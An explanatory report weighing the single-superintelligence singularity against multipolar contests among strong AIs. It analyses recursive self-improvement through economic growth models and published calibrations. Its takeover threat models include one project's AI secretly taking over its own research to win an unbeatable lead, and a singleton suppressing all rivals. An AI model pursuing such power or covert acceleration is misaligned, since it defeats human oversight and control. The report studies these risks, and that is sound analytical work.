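# Is a singularity from a single all-knowing AI plausible, and how does it differ from strong AIs contesting each other?

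## The two scenarios and what each one claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven change becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer what follows. In the best-known version, a single artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly improves itself and before long knows more or less everything and has no rival. In a second forecast, several strong AIs, built by different companies or states, compete for control of the world, with no single winner.

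Each forecast consists of separate claims, and a reader can believe some of them without the rest. People tend to accept or reject it whole.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 memorial essay, *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation about accelerating technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it doesn't mention thinking machines.

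The statistician I. J. Good (1959) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He developed this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers date to 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

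Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas and established the name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He was more pessimistic than Good, who had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted that condition but did not believe anyone could meet it.

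The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the question of who ends up in charge. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. How one leading AI project could bring about such a world is a central topic of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The "single" in "single all-knowing AI" was therefore a later addition. In a 1951 passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Alan Turing expected multiple machines to take control after sharpening their wits by talking to one another.

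### What the words mean

"Singularity" now has several meanings. According to the futurist publisher Transpolitica, Singularity University, a teaching organisation, uses it to mean little more than the disruption of an industry by a fast-improving technology such as digital photography. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for a period in which technological change transforms human life irreversibly. Others mean the moment when an AI becomes self-aware. This section's opening definition stays close to Vinge's because loss of foresight and control is what matters for judging the two scenarios.

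An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, is a rapid escalation of ability that begins once machines can design better machines, though it need not go on forever. It is driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way, since developers use AI to write code for new AI systems. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

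"Singularity" has a narrower meaning in mathematics, which causes some confusion. If an AI's ability doubles every year, it grows without limit but is still finite on any given date. With singular growth, the first doubling might take twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. These times add up to twenty-four months, and ability passes every finite level before then. Ord points out that probably nobody who works with such models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. They expect the model to fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of ability, and then to fail as some limit takes over. The objection that nothing physical can be infinite therefore doesn't refute the forecast.

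"Strong AI" has two senses as well. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally understand things, rather than just behave as if it did. Searle argued that the claim was false, and Vinge granted that if Searle was right, the Singularity might never come. That concedes too much, because Good's argument only requires a machine that can do the design work, and a machine with no inner life might do it. Transpolitica likewise says the dangers come from new capabilities, whether or not the system has conscious thoughts or feelings.

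This report uses "strong AI" in the second sense, which concerns ability: AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, whether or not it is conscious. This is close to what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and directed and checked by human researchers, defines AGI as systems capable of most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Small changes in such definitions change forecasts greatly. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to install the machines.

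### The first scenario as five claims

The story of the single all-knowing AI holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The loop sustains itself. AI has to speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without ever more people and chips from outside. Evidence that AI helps its developers is relevant, but a helpful tool and a self-sustaining loop are different things.

2. The change is abrupt. A loop can sustain itself and still be slow, if each trip around it takes years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique by a philosopher, reports Bostrom's categories: a fast takeoff (the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it) lasts minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one lasts months or years. Thorstad also shows how tame ordinary exponential growth can be. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350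 years. Even with a doubling every two years it would take twenty.

3. The ability is general. Good's definition covers all the intellectual activities of any person. A system that was superb at AI research and poor at everything else could keep the loop turning, and people would still outdo it in business, war and politics.

4. The system is all-knowing, or near it. This is the odd one out, because the founding texts do not assert it. Good asked for a machine that surpasses any person. Among the later authors whom Thorstad surveys, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the target at a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and David Chalmers imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. All of these are enormous, and all of them leave plenty that the machine does not know.

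5. One system stays ahead of all others. Bostrom's term for a sufficient lead is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. A holder who used it to the full would create a singleton, Bostrom's name for the world with one agency at the top and no effective rival. He lists two powers that a singleton would have: it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Knowing everything is not on the list. Nor does a singleton have to be a machine, since a democratic world republic would qualify.

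Following earlier authors, Thorstad divides the hypothesis differently, into a quantity (general intelligence), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. This roughly covers the first three claims but leaves out the fourth and fifth, and Thorstad refers to "artificial agents" in the plural throughout. The version that philosophers argue about therefore claims less than the popular one. Refuting it would also refute the popular version, but an argument for it would not support the last two claims.

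### The second scenario as three claims

For strong AIs to contest the world among themselves, three things have to hold.

For strong AIs to contest each other, several systems of comparable strength must first exist. A world with several strong AIs, or several powers using them, is multipolar if none can dominate the others. The number of systems may not match the number of sides. A million copies of one model might all pursue the same goal, and *Paths to singleton*, an undated essay that sorts takeoff arguments by their assumptions, treats agents with identical goals as effectively one agent. But one model rented to two hostile governments could serve two sides.

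The contest scenario also requires the strong AIs to have conflicting aims, which they might not. Bostrom considers the possibility that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same values, and he counts the result as a singleton even though nobody has conquered anyone.

Last, the systems have to fight, when they could instead trade, merge or divide the territory. Conflicting aims don't always lead to fighting, and companies that want the same customers rarely use violence against each other. *Paths to singleton* explains that strong parties usually leave weak ones standing because conquest takes many resources and destroys much of what the conqueror wanted, above all the skills of the people conquered. Both reasons could fail to apply to AIs, since a victor could copy software or reuse hardware. However, AIs might also be able to agree on terms of surrender and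 even, unlike people, rewrite their own goals to give some weight to the weaker party's wishes. The essay is explicitly not an empirical investigation, but it is useful for showing how many steps lie between the existence of several AIs and a war among them.

### Speed and number are separate questions

Several attempts to map the debate separate the speed of AI takeoff from the number of systems that end up with power, though many discussions assume that a fast takeoff means one winner and a slow one means many. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists speed and "polarity" (how concentrated power is among AI systems) as separate factors. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a model of the arguments with separate outputs for the pace of economic growth after high-level machine intelligence and for whether capabilities end up spread among many comparable systems. All four combinations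 of fast or slow takeoff and one or many winners are possible, and there is a plausible case for each.

| | One comes out ahead | Several remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One project's AI takes over its own research in secret and turns a lead of weeks into an unbeatable one. | The key method leaks, or several projects discover it within weeks of each other, and all of them shoot up together. |
| Gradual | One power grows slightly faster than the rest for decades, or states slowly hand authority to a world body. | Developers sell or rent out each advance, rivals copy it, and no lead lasts. |

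The columns and the rows tend to be connected. Ord notes that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. In a made-up example, a leader three months ahead is about 19% more capable than its rival if ability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The gap grows this much only if the rival stays three months behind. A stolen file or a published method can cut the delay to days, and then faster improvement helps everyone who has the method.

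A single winner could also emerge gradually, though this route gets less attention. A 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* on the blog Productivity Readers quotes Bostrom on the possibility that the leading project attains a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". One way this could happen is through compounding growth. If one power grows at 15% a year and another at 10%, the ratio of the first's size to the second's nearly quadruples in thirty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reason similarly about countries in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that if authoritarian states reinvest more of their output, rapid industrial growth could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. They are discussing very rapid growth, but differences in growth rates also compound when growth is slower. The other way is political. Bostrom sees a long trend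 from bands to chiefdoms to nation states to international institutions, and in his opinion it will more likely than not end, eventually, in a singleton. He also notes that wider use of cryptography could push the other way.

Well-known forecasters also combine the parts of these scenarios differently. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, sorts their positions by whether they include an intelligence explosion, a sudden jump by one project, and a single winner. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" has all three. Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" has only the explosion. The entry for Daniel Kokotajlo has an explosion and a winner but no sudden jump, with a note that he has more than one scenario in mind. These are a wiki editor's short labels for long arguments, so they are weak evidence of what each person thinks. Still, they show that "slow takeoff" can be a misleading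 name, because Christiano's version includes an explosion, and "slow" refers to the large changes in the world that come before it.

### How to combine the claims

A scenario made of several claims is at most as probable as its least probable claim, and usually a good deal less so. To find the probability of all five together, start with the first. Then ask how likely the second is if the first is true, how likely the third is if the first two are true, and so on, and multiply:

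P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

If each of the five factors were 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the running product would be 60%, 36%, 22%, 13% and 8%. Someone with these estimates would consider each step more likely than not, given the earlier ones, but should give the whole story only about an 8% chance.

The most common mistake in this calculation is to estimate the chance of each claim separately and then multiply, as though the claims were independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loop has a 60% chance of sustaining itself, and that abrupt change has a 90% chance if it does and a 15% chance if it does not. Abrupt change then has a 60% chance overall (54% with the loop and 6% without it). Multiplying 60% by 60% gives 36%, but the true chance of both is 54%, because the two claims tend to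 be true together. If five claims each have a 60% chance, the chance of all five could be anything from zero to 60%, depending on how they are linked. Links can also make claims less likely to be true together. If self-improvement turns out to take few resources, rivals can do it too, so the conditions that make the first claim true may make the fifth less likely.

The other mistake is to include a claim that the danger does not need, such as omniscience. A system that can outplan its opponents and defend its position meets the requirements for Bostrom's singleton, even if there is much it does not know. Dropping omniscience, the fourth claim, raises the illustrative product from 8% to about 13%. The fifth probability should then be re-estimated given only claims 1 to 3, and the result is a little under 13% if a system that is far from all-knowing would find it harder to stay ahead. Abruptness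 may also be unnecessary, because the gradual route can end with one power on top too. Multiplying all five numbers gives the probability of one detailed scenario, so a result of 8% does not imply a 92% chance of safety, because other bad outcomes are possible.

The same rule applies to the second scenario. Three claims, each with a 60% probability given those before it, have about a 22% chance of all being true. That figure and the 8% do not have to add up to 100%, because the world might match neither scenario or parts of both. *Paths to singleton* allows for a multipolar world that later becomes a singleton. If several AIs fight and one wins, both forecasts come partly true, at different dates.

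## Is the self-improvement loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The first claim of the single-AI scenario is that AI progress can keep accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Two critics, an AI researcher and a philosopher, have argued that this won't happen. Some steps in their arguments fail, and the ones that hold concern quantities economists have recently tried to measure.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

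François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an organisation that Yudkowsky founded.)

Chollet first argues that intelligence depends on its setting. A brain works because it has a certain body, upbringing and set of problems to solve. He asks whether a human brain placed in an octopus would survive even a few days, and points out that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence. He concludes that improving the brain alone would eventually stop having any effect, just as a factory gains nothing from a faster conveyor belt if the rest of the line stays the same. For mathematical support, he cites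 the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems.

The theorem is true, but it doesn't support his argument, because it covers "all possible problems", and the huge majority of those have no pattern, unlike the world we live in. In a world with regularities, some methods work across far more situations than others, and an intelligence explosion requires no more generality than that. Yudkowsky illustrates this kind of generality with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next toss, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. Whatever the bias is, somebody who starts out knowing nothing about the coin and uses the rule soon predicts nearly as well as somebody who knew the bias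 all along. A person is more general still, since she would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while the rule would keep giving heads a probability of about one half.

Chollet is more convincing when he says that any mind needs experience of the setting it works in, but he gives no reason to think it needs a lot. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This refutes the idea that one system can never surpass what a whole civilisation has built up, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. A Go program can play millions of games and get each result immediately, whereas testing a new idea for training a model requires running it on real chips and waiting for the result.

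Chollet also argues that if brains were what mattered, the people with the highest IQs would already be taking over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that none is a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than the average. The smartest chimpanzees never built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that humans couldn't either. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger, because a narrow range of brains is poor evidence about brains outside that range.

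The essay's most relevant evidence on the loop comes from self-improving systems that already exist. Manufacturing robots help make better robots, conquests fund larger armies, and investments return money to invest. Chollet considers science the closest comparison to a self-improving AI, and he thinks it advances at a roughly constant speed. In his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. *The Singularity is not coming*, an earlier essay of his, reported roughly linear progress in every field he knew. His explanation is that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, returns diminish and opposing forces appear.

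Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially for a long time, so people must have found ways around one bottleneck after another. This refutes Chollet's broadest claim, that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, but not his narrower one. The world economy grew with ever more workers, machines and researchers, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue after those stopped growing. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect inside a single unified agent, but he offers no evidence for that diagnosis in the MIRI reply.

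### Thorstad on growth assumptions

Thorstad concedes far more than Chollet does. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design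 ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design what he designed. Both objections hold. One early success can't show that design ability would keep rising in proportion to intelligence through a thousandfold improvement.

Thorstad also criticizes Bostrom, who calculates the speed of improvement by dividing "optimization power" (design effort, weighted by quality) by "recalcitrance" (how much effort one unit of improvement takes). If recalcitrance stays constant and the system's own effort rises in line with its intelligence, growth is only exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He defends this with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, assuming that roughly constant effort produced it. Thorstad shows that this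 assumption is wrong. Economists estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research.

Thorstad sees this as an example of how good ideas generally get harder to find. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and a machine that replaces the angler still has only the harder ones left to catch.

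The pattern is real, but it is compatible with self-sustaining acceleration, as his own example shows. From 1971 to 2014, a doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings of the transistor count, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is about four doublings. By this arithmetic, each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of the product. Transistors couldn't do semiconductor research, but if they had been able to do it in proportion to their number, each round of progress would have supplied several times the research effort needed for the next. Whether acceleration sustains itself therefore depends on how fast the returns to research diminish compared with how much the improved product adds to the research.

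Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic by design. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The same doubt applies to Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly. Avoiding it requires asking how much AI research speeds up as AI improves, rather than how fast intelligence itself grows.

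### A growth equation with three outcomes

Let A stand for the level of AI technology. The simplest equation for a thing that contributes to its own improvement is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly the present level, A, feeds into further progress. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, kA^(r−1). When r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so progress continues but slows in percentage terms. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and growth is singular if r stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

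Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| r | A after 6 months | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 400 | Passes every finite level at year 2 |

After six months the three paths look so alike that someone with noisy data could not tell them apart. A self-sustaining loop can also be slow. With r at 1.1 and the same k, the blow-up comes in year 10. Every row of the table involves recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense, including the one where the gains taper off.

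In these terms, Bostrom's falling recalcitrance amounts to r = 2, and Chollet's linear progress would be r = 0 if the effort behind it were constant, though neither man measured r.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that makes r less mysterious. With L for the amount of research labour, it is often written as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

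The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. The paper is by a group of economists, two of them at the AI-evaluation organisation METR. In their version, A is algorithmic efficiency, so if A doubles, developers can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power.

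If the number of researchers is fixed, r equals 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. This formalizes Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates below 1 for farming, semiconductors, software and AI algorithms. With a constant number of human researchers, growth would therefore slow, as Thorstad expects.

AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms make more capable models, and those models do more of the research that finds better algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. To use invented numbers, if 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.2%, the path contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If β is 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and progress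 still slows. If the 0.2 were 0.3, the total would be 1.1, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The product of the two elasticities also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If we redefine capability so that every percentage gain is twice as large, the first elasticity doubles, the second halves, and the product stays the same. We therefore don't need to decide whether intelligence "really" grows linearly or exponentially.

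It also means that full automation of research isn't sufficient for an explosion if each discovery makes the next one hard enough, so Good was wrong that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Full automation isn't necessary either, at least in principle, because a partly automated loop can have a total above 1.

### A calibration that falls short

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors that somebody could measure:

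return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

One estimate of the return to research comes from past growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs, mainly staff and chips for experiments, both roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Models trained with about 2.7 times as much computing tend to score 6.5 points higher. They assume that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would raise the score by the same amount, so they set the last factor at 6.5.

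Nobody has measured the middle factor well. For the product to exceed 1, this factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points, and the next tripling takes three times the research effort. So the loop keeps pace only if those seven points triple research effort by themselves, without hiring or new chips. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 from the AI company Anthropic scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

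One estimate of the loop's strength compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive, and one METR study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and from that rate the estimate puts the loop at 0.56 times the strength it needs to sustain itself.

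Technical workers in a METR survey reported lower gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. The table applies the same formula to those figures. Only the 9% is an estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, and the table's other results are arithmetic.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
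| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.01 |

To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive over this range of models (last row), far more than the reported gains.

There are good reasons to think that even 0.56 is too high. It rests on people's estimates of their own productivity, and the paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on more than labour. In one estimate the paper cites, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and most of the rest went on computing. If a fourfold gain applies to only a third of the inputs, total effort rises by a factor of about 1.6, and the strength of the loop drops to 0.19.

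But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the authors expect the response to be rising. If productivity had reached only 1.4 times its starting level after the first ten points and four times after sixteen, each of the last six points would have raised it by about 19%. The loop would then currently be above the threshold, even though the average was far below it. These numbers are invented, but the survey data don't rule them out.

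The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a study that found that efficiency tripled each year up to 2023, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain for the whole process of building a model. If efficiency grew tenfold while research inputs tripled, the return would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the fourfold productivity gain would put the loop at 1.18. Research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would lower the return again. The calibration therefore suggests that the loop probably can't sustain itself yet, but it gives little confidence about next year.

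The middle factor can also be estimated without surveys. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth as much to a laboratory as running 16 to 35% more copies of its AI. That gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which no laboratory publishes. If a point is worth 35% more copies, that share would have to be about half for the loop to reach the threshold. If it is worth 16%, even spending the whole budget this way would fall slightly short. The share was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

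### A calibration that just passes

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI-governance institute GovAI, reaches a more favourable answer in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He objects that in the Jones model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

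He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no computing for its own tasks, but the tasks that only people can do hold up progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, and the amount of AI labour never grows.

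Each kind of progress has its own return, which must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself. The return on efficiency is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

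The return on capability takes more steps to estimate, since nobody has a list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. From this he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Finally, he accounts for how hard it is to make up for a shortage of one kind of task by doing more of another. He arrives at a return of 3.45, far above 1.

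Both figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so he considers it the more likely obstacle. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The tenfold estimate of annual efficiency growth affects the other calibration just as much.

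The capability figure is the less reliable of the two, despite its comfortable margin. METR chose its tasks to test models, and there's no strong reason to think the tasks' lengths match those of work inside an AI laboratory. The 60% also depends on very long tasks following the same statistical pattern as shorter ones. If part of AI research is work that takes months and is hard to divide, each doubling of the horizon would automate much less of the research.

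### Why the two results differ

The two papers nearly agree on the return to research, which is 1 for Cunningham and colleagues and 1.07 for Tadepalli. They differ on how much research effort rises when AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from recent experience that a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by at most 0.56%. Tadepalli calculates the long-run response if present trends continue. Improving AI adds little to total research labour while AI supplies only a small part of it. The response strengthens as AI takes over more tasks, and in his model it eventually reaches one for one, provided that capability keeps growing fast enough to stop human work from holding it back.

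Both can be right, because the loop may be too weak to sustain itself now and still become strong enough later without any change in the trends. Tadepalli's result describes a model's long-run behavior, and he doesn't say when the acceleration would start.

The papers also differ in how they count computing. Cunningham and colleagues include the chips that laboratories use for experiments in research effort, while Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Leaving out experiments, which he calls a major limitation, makes his calibration more favourable to the loop. It is less favourable in another respect, because it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. His model would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task.

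In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered the simpler question of what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. At that point, every gain in efficiency would effectively add researchers, and only the return to research would matter. Tadepalli reports that they put this return between 1 and 4. Other central estimates he collects range from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, so full automation would probably be enough to start an acceleration if computing for experiments were not a constraint. Full automation and sufficient computing are both large assumptions, and the estimates come from periods when human researchers did nearly all the work and had more chips every year.

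### Bottlenecks

Thorstad explains bottlenecks with an algorithm in which only nine tenths of the steps can run faster. However fast those steps become, the whole algorithm will run at most ten times faster. The same reasoning applies to research when people still have to do a tenth of the work.

How tight the limit is depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists express this with an elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is zero when tasks can't replace each other at all. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing, research can exceed what people would do alone by a factor of at most

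(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With α at 0.9 and σ at zero, the ceiling is Thorstad's factor of ten. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, it is about 370, so the bottleneck matters much less. The ceiling also rises whenever AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. Thorstad is right that a fixed bottleneck ends the acceleration, but he doesn't show that the bottleneck would stay fixed.

**Human judgement.** The last tasks left to people may be those that need what researchers call taste, such as choosing which experiment is worth running. The evidence on this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by its models, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But when METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model,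 the agents found some improvements very cheaply and then almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding more, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run and the human cost from interviews, but they fit the idea that present systems find the easy improvements quickly and then stall.

AI that helps with some steps more than others can also produce a temporary spurt of progress. If two necessary steps each use half the computing, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, the total falls only by half. Progress looks explosive while the easy step is improving, then slows to the pace at which the hard step improves.

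**Computing for experiments.** A laboratory with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before would have far more ideas than it could test. Experiments already use most of the computing. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether labour can replace experimental computing by looking at how laboratories changed their mix of the two when relative prices changed. Their results were inconclusive, because the two inputs looked like good substitutes or like a pair that must grow together, depending on how they set up the estimate.

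In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but kept ordinary computers, progress would speed up perhaps fiftyfold, partly because they would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. His guess allows for a large bottleneck but still implies a big acceleration. No data supports the number. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could collect some by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra chips and comparing their output, though they admit this would be expensive.

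**Data.** Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge claims that most of it does. Filtering training text probably gives a one-time gain. Data for later stages of training is a less rigid limit, because AI systems could help design the practice tasks that produce it. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite finds that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely.

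**Most of the measured gain in efficiency may depend on scale.** This may be the most serious objection, because both calibrations rely on that measurement. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and projected the differences to the largest training runs. As Tadepalli reports their figures, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with a factor of 2,700 coming from changes whose benefit depends on scale and only about 2.6 from changes whose benefit does not. If the factor of 2.6 were the right measure, efficiency would have grown by about 9% a year, and Tadepalli's return on efficiency would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, far too low for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips to sustain itself.

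Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula, capability = efficiency × training computing power, is wrong. They give an extreme alternative in which efficiency gains stop mattering once efficiency matches the available computing power. With computing power fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

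They also reply that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were constantly scaling up, and had no reason to look for others and no way to profit from them. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems would search for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, and if it's right, the record of 2012 to 2023 understates what a loop with fixed computing could achieve. But it's a hypothesis about research that nobody has yet done on a large scale, while Gundlach and colleagues have experimental evidence.

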